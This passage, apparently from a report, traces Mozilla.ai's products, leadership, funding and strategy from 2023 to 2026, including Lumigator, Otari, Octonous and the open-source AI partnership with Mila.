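Virtualization Review wrote that Mozilla might be "fighting an uphill battle" against companies that had spent heavily on proprietary AI. Nobody has to use an open-source safety tool, so the companies that cause the most concern can ignore it.

Surman again answered by citing Firefox, telling ITPro that Microsoft had held 98% of the browser market before Firefox opened it up. Pierce argued more modestly that Firefox, though no longer a leading browser, was popular enough "to get Mozilla in the room" when the industry made decisions. Neither argument carries over easily to Mozilla.ai, because Firefox's influence came from its users and the new company had no users.

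The strength of the objection depends on who would benefit from the tool. A law firm that could lose a case over an invented citation has good reason to pay for software that checks a chatbot's sources, but a social network that earns more the longer people watch has little reason to install a recommender that users can steer. Mozilla.ai could therefore hope to spread its generative AI tools without a change in the law, but its recommendation systems would probably need pressure from regulators, or at least from competitors that advertised user control.

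Some Slashdot readers doubted that safety tools could work at all. One compared them to a lockpick that locksmiths can use but burglars cannot, arguing that whether software does harm depends on the user's intentions. This objection is reasonable for filters that refuse dangerous requests but weaker for software that checks facts, because whether a claim is true does not depend on the user's intentions.

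### Profit and mission

OpenAI was the obvious warning in March 2023. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and described its research as "free from financial obligations", a phrase Virtualization Review quoted. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise money from investors. By the time Mozilla.ai launched, OpenAI was withholding details of GPT-4, and Microsoft was on course for a 49% stake. Virtualization Review blamed the investments for the change of direction, while Computing attributed the secrecy to competition. Both explanations could apply to any company that has to raise large sums to keep up with its rivals.

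Mozilla.ai had a similar formal structure, with a nonprofit in control of a business. But at launch it had no outside shareholders and no plan to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, so it could avoid the costs that had driven OpenAI to investors. Muhlheim and Plohman argued that the Foundation's sole ownership of Mozilla Corporation lets Mozilla put users' welfare ahead of profit. They also explained that Mozilla needed companies because, as it grew into a maker of products, donations alone could not pay for the technical work.

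Mozilla now asks all its organisations to meet what it calls a double bottom line of mission and money. In its 2025 account of the policy, Mozilla said it aimed to offer people trustworthy AI, or no AI if they prefer, and to diversify its revenue. These goals can conflict, since a company might earn more by keeping its best features closed. Whoever controls the board decides what to do in such cases, and in March 2023 that was the Foundation. But the first $30 million would run out within a few years, and if Mozilla.ai then turned to outside investors, they would probably want some influence over these decisions too.

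## What became of the launch promises, 2023 to 2026

### The research years and Lumigator

Surman and Draief had hoped to ship some code in 2023. There appears to be no public record of a tool from that year, though the company may have released smaller pieces of code that drew little notice. Well over a year after the launch, Muhlheim and Plohman still described Mozilla.ai as recruiting staff and "developing exploratory projects". They said its goal was to make open-source AI popular with developers and hobbyists, and did not mention trust.

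The first substantial tool seems to have been Lumigator, which helps developers choose a language model. Mozilla's *Introducing Lumigator* cites a 2024 report on the state of AI, so the tool came out that year at the earliest. Mozilla explained that developers had plenty of metrics but no standard way to compare models, and that many teams simply followed the hype. *Introducing Lumigator*, on Mozilla.ai's own blog, describes the main steps. For a developer who wants to summarise documents, they run roughly as follows:

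1. The developer chooses summarisation as the task and supplies a set of texts, each with a good summary to serve as the standard.
2. The developer picks several models.
3. Lumigator has every model summarise the same texts.
4. It selects metrics that suit the task and scores each model's summaries against the standard ones.
5. The developer compares the scores and downloads the detailed results.

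Lumigator evaluates summaries with three metrics. ROUGE counts the words or phrases that two texts share, METEOR also gives credit for synonyms and different forms of a word, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare meanings. Mozilla.ai warned users about the limits of all three in *Evaluating DeepSeek V3 with Lumigator*.

An example shows why the warning matters. Suppose the standard summary is "AOL gave the Foundation $2 million". The false summary "Microsoft gave the Foundation $2 million" shares five of its six words and scores 0.83 out of 1 on the simplest form of ROUGE. The true summary "The nonprofit received two million dollars from AOL" shares only three words and scores 0.43. The other two metrics would score the true summary higher than ROUGE does, but they can also give a high score to a sentence with one wrong name.

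Lumigator partly met the promise of safer and more transparent generative AI by making the choice of a model more transparent. It did not fulfill the more ambitious idea of 2023, which was to let chatbot users question an answer. It also attracted few developers. SourcePulse's *lumigator by mozilla-ai* counted 256 stars, which are programmers' bookmarks on the code-hosting site GitHub, about a year after the project began.

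The difficulty of comparing models may not have been a pressing enough problem. In a survey of 1,411 developers for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 18% named it as a challenge, fewer than named computing costs (27%), security and compliance (26%) or maintenance (24%).

### Mozilla's verdict on its agenda in 2024

In February 2024 Mozilla reviewed its progress on the four goals of the 2020 white paper. Draief contributed to the review. Surman and colleagues reported progress on guardrails for AI systems and a growing number of people working on trustworthy AI, but they found that the AI ecosystem had become "increasingly closed and concentrated".

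This verdict was fairly candid, since concentration was one of the main things Mozilla had set out to change. But it is hard to test. The 2020 goals had no numbers or dates, so Mozilla could list what it and others had done but not measure how far along they were. Mozilla was also assessing its own work, although it published the paper as version 0.9 and asked the public for comments, as it had in 2020.

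The review is weak evidence of whether Mozilla.ai was a good idea, because the company was only eleven months old at the time. But its emphasis on open source helps explain why, from 2025, Mozilla.ai concentrated on making open models easier to use.

### The turn to revenue in 2025

Mozilla.ai changed leaders twice in about two years. Early in 2025, heise online's *New sources of revenue sought* reported that Jane Silber was interim chief executive and that Raffi Krikorian had become chairman of the board. Krikorian was then chief technology officer of Emerson Collective, a philanthropic investment company, and had worked at Twitter and Uber. John Dickerson took over as chief executive in mid-March. He had been a tenured professor at the University of Maryland and had co-founded ArthurAI, which monitors AI systems for businesses. ArthurAI had raised $55 million.

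In SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla.ai charts a new course with a turn toward profitability* (2025), Dickerson said Mozilla.ai had begun as "more of a pure R&D lab" and that his job was to turn it into a business with revenue and outside capital, so that it would no longer rely only on the Mozilla Foundation. His description fits the first two years better than "startup," which is what Surman had called it from the first day.

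By August 2025 the company had free tools for developers. Several of them deal with AI agents, programs in which a language model uses other software to carry out a task in several steps. Agents often reach that software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic open-sourced. The last column shows which tools were still in the menu of the company's homepage, *We're building a future where AI works for you*, in late 2026.

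| Tool | What it does | Still in the menu |
|---|---|---|
| any-llm | Lets a program send requests to models from different providers in one format | Yes |
| any-agent | Runs and tests agents across different frameworks | No |
| any-guardrail | Gives developers one way to use different guardrail models, which screen requests and answers | Yes |
| mcpd | Manages the MCP servers that connect agents to other software | Yes |
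| Blueprints | Offers templates for open-source AI applications | Yes |
| Lumigator | Compares language models | No |

Most of these tools let developers swap one part for another. Each model provider has its own format for requests, so a developer who switches provider normally has to rewrite some code. With any-llm, the developer writes the request once and changes a setting to switch. This addresses Surman's complaint about consolidation more directly than the trust layer did, because a customer who can leave easily is harder to overcharge. But it also makes closed models as easy to choose as open ones.

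Mozilla.ai's closest product to the trust layer is any-guardrail, a common interface to guardrail models, many of which other developers had trained. These models mostly look for abusive content and for hidden instructions that try to hijack an agent. The company therefore kept its promise of tools for safer generative AI, but in a different and more modest form than a program that checks a chatbot's claims against sources.

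Dickerson also planned a commercial product for October 2025. It would let office workers who were not programmers create agents to take over repetitive tasks. It would use Mozilla.ai's open-source components but would not itself be open source.

This is defensible. Surman and Draief had promised an open-source toolkit for building products, but they never said that every product would be open. The libraries remained available under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use and change them, even in closed software. The company also needed income, and a program is easier to charge for if competitors cannot copy it.

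But an agent that reads an employee's files and acts on them requires more trust than a software library does. When the code is closed, customers have to rely on Mozilla.ai's account of what the agent does with their data. Dickerson said customers with strict data protection rules might be able to run the product on their own premises, which would keep the data in-house but would not let them inspect the code. Closed code fits poorly with the transparency and openness Mozilla called for at the launch.

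Surman later argued that openness comes in degrees. In Mozilla's August 2026 post *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, he summarised a framework for examining a system's code, data, model weights and documentation separately. The framework is useful for describing a closed product made of open parts, but by design it sets no correct level of openness, so it can't settle whether Mozilla.ai chose the right one. Mozilla.ai's choice seems compatible with what Mozilla promised developers in 2023, but harder to reconcile with what Mozilla told the public about trust.

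### Octonous and Otari

Octonous closely matches the product Dickerson described and is presumably the same one. A user connects it to their work applications and describes a task in ordinary language. The agent shows its steps, and the user reviews and approves each action before it runs. Users can also schedule tasks. In *Octonous*, the company said the product connects to applications directly, without sending data through another firm's login service, and encrypts chat histories. On its homepage, the company describes Otari, but not Octonous, as open source.

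Mozilla.ai held user workshops in Lisbon in March 2026 and in Berlin in April. According to *Octonous Open Beta*, people liked being able to see every step and to stop anything from being sent without their consent, but many did not know what to use the assistant for. The approval step is probably the clearest example of the 2020 principle of agency in anything the company has made. It works only if people read what they approve, and they may stop reading once the agent has been right repeatedly.

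Otari is a gateway for engineering teams, a program that sits between a company's applications and the language models they use. When an application sends a request, Otari checks its access key and the remaining budget, passes the request to a model, and records the cost and any errors. It can also apply guardrails and try another provider if one fails. *Introducing Otari* justifies the product by arguing that developers could now get access to models easily but had trouble operating them.

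The gateway is open source, and anyone can run it free on their own machines. This is more open than the arrangement Dickerson described in 2025, because customers can inspect the code that handles their requests. Mozilla.ai earns money from a hosted version, subscriptions for programmers and work for larger companies.

*The Control Layer*, a Mozilla.ai post about Otari, repeats the 2023 warning about power in the hands of a few providers and promises organisations "genuine agency over their AI". In 2020, agency had meant control by the person using a product. Otari gives control to employers, who can limit each employee's spending and see how much each one uses. Businesses have good reasons to want this, but it doesn't help people who use a chatbot or watch a video feed.

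### Users, revenue and the missing funding round

Otari's customers can buy credit and spend it at the providers' list prices. According to *Otari by Mozilla AI*, the company charges a 4.5% fee when they add credit and nothing when they use their own accounts with providers. Customers would have to buy about $151 million of credit a year for the fees to cover the $6.8 million that a team of 25 might cost. To support itself, Mozilla.ai will have to get most of its income from subscriptions and contracts with companies.

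Otari also has a much larger rival in OpenRouter, another service that passes requests to many models. OpenRouter is popular enough that Mozilla used its traffic to measure the whole market. In August 2026, the payments company Stripe agreed to buy it. Otari's main advantage is that a company can run the whole gateway itself.

There are no public revenue figures for Otari or Octonous, and the usage figures are small. SourcePulse's *otari by mozilla-ai* listed 267 stars three months after the project began. The best recent evidence comes from a two-week online programming contest that ended on 11 November 2026. *What Devs Wilding Hackathon taught us about Otari* (Rein, 2026) reported that 252 people registered and 98 submitted a project. The winner, Hitakshi Arora, built a team of AI assistants for the messaging program Slack and made 26 contributions to Otari and any-llm. Contest participation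 does not show how many businesses rely on Otari or pay for it.

The contest does show that outsiders will improve the code. Participants opened 165 issues and fixed several serious faults. Before the fixes, a single request could exceed the customer's spending limit, and Otari let requests through when a safety check failed to reach a decision. It now blocks those requests. The faults suggest that the product was still immature, since spending limits and safety checks are among the main reasons to use it. The repairs are a small success for the 2023 idea of a community that builds trustworthy tools together.

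Dickerson had planned to seek a Series A, usually a startup's first large round of venture capital, in early 2026. There is no public record of one. VCBacked's *Mozilla.ai* (2023), a funding database entry that was online in August 2026, lists only the original $30 million. Such databases can be incomplete, and this one calls the money a grant, but a company that wants customers would normally announce a new investor. AI Engineer's *Mozilla.ai*, a profile checked that month, described a business still "working toward product-market fit", meaning it had yet to find a product that enough people wanted.

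A team of 25 would have used up $30 million between early 2026 and late 2027. Mozilla said in its 2025 report that it would invest more in Mozilla.ai during 2026, but didn't give an amount. Mozilla.ai therefore probably still depends on Mozilla, although Dickerson had come to change that.

### Recommendation systems, allies and independence

Mozilla.ai appears to have dropped its plan for recommendation systems that users could steer. None is among its products or open tools, and there is no public record of a release or of a decision to stop. It probably dropped the plan because demand was weak, while companies adopting language models needed immediate help with costs and security.

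Mozilla did build a network of allies, but mostly through organisations other than Mozilla.ai. In 2024 it and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 researchers, builders and policy experts to work out what openness means in AI. By the end of 2025 Mozilla held shares in more than 50 startups. In September 2026 it announced a partnership with the French model developer Mistral, on the Firefox side of the organisation. Surman called the coalition "a rebel alliance of sorts", according to eWeek's *Mozilla’s $1.4B AI Rebel Alliance Strategy*. The $1.4 billion in the title is the size of Mozilla's reserves, more than ten times what Mozilla planned to spend on AI in 2026.

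Mozilla.ai's legal form allowed it to set up further companies, but there is no public record of a spin-out. Mozilla created a data-sharing platform, Mozilla Data Collective, as an organisation separate from Mozilla.ai.

Mozilla.ai remains independent of outside investors and under the control of a nonprofit. In June 2026, according to Mozilla, a new nonprofit, Mozilla.org, took over ownership of the operating companies. The Foundation appoints most of Mozilla.org's board. Mozilla.org also decides how to divide money among the organisations, so Mozilla.ai now has to compete with the others for funds. Its homepage gives its legal name as MZL.AI, PBC, where PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

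Mozilla.ai is only partly independent of the large AI companies. Otari's instructions show programmers how to use it with Anthropic's Claude, and Amazon's cloud is one of its model providers. Mozilla.ai also earns more in fees when customers spend more on closed models through Otari. The trust layer had the same difficulty in 2023, though Otari makes it easier to move to an open model later.

### Who built the open models of 2026

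Much of the open ecosystem that Surman wanted now exists. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. It compared the longest tasks that models could complete half the time, measuring length by how long a person would need. The closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the open models could. Closed models had been doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so this lead equaled about 4.4 months of progress. Open models had been doubling theirs faster, every 3.9 months, but Mozilla noted that the gap reopened with each new round of releases.

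In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, by volume of text, were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. Otari's website shows four models for its coding subscriptions (GLM, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen), all of them Chinese. Mozilla.ai built none of these models. The Chinese models came from companies with large budgets, not from the publicly funded research clouds that Surman and Draief had proposed.

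Most of these models are open only in a limited sense. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none supplied the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check whether such a model was trained on private data or a slanted choice of texts. Krikorian, who became Mozilla's chief technology officer in late 2025, pointed in his introduction to a Swiss public consortium that had released its model's weights, data and training code. Full openness is therefore possible, but the most popular developers do not practise it.

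Mozilla justifies its work by pointing to the problems developers have with open models after downloading them. In its survey, 79% of developers who were adding AI to software used open models, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla blamed poor tools. That conclusion serves its interests, since Mozilla.ai makes tools, but there is some evidence for it. Developers who had given up on open models complained more about operating them than those who still used them did, while both groups mentioned cost about equally often. Hogg (2026), in *What tech leaders should take from Mozilla's inaugural open source AI report*, similarly concluded from the first edition in July that the main competition had moved to the harness, the software around a model.

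### The project with Mila

Mozilla is now paying others to build part of that software. On 17 September 2026, Mozilla and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, announced a package that organisations could install on their own computers. A small manufacturer, for instance, could use an AI assistant to search its manuals and old project files without sending them to an outside company. The package will consist of an open standard, which lets users swap one component for another, and a working version that follows the standard.

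BetaKit's *Mila and Mozilla announce plans to build open-source AI for businesses* (2026) reported that Mozilla supplied the first C$5 million and that the partners expected to publish technical standards within six months. Mila leads the technical work. The Canadian government supports the project, and the computer maker Hypertec is adding C$1 million.

The aim is very close to the open-source stack that Surman wanted Mozilla.ai to build in 2023. Mozilla had already listed that ambition in its 2025 report under "new initiatives" led by Krikorian, and described Mozilla.ai more narrowly as a maker of developer tools. Otari's gateway could become one component, but Mila now has the job of assembling the whole stack.
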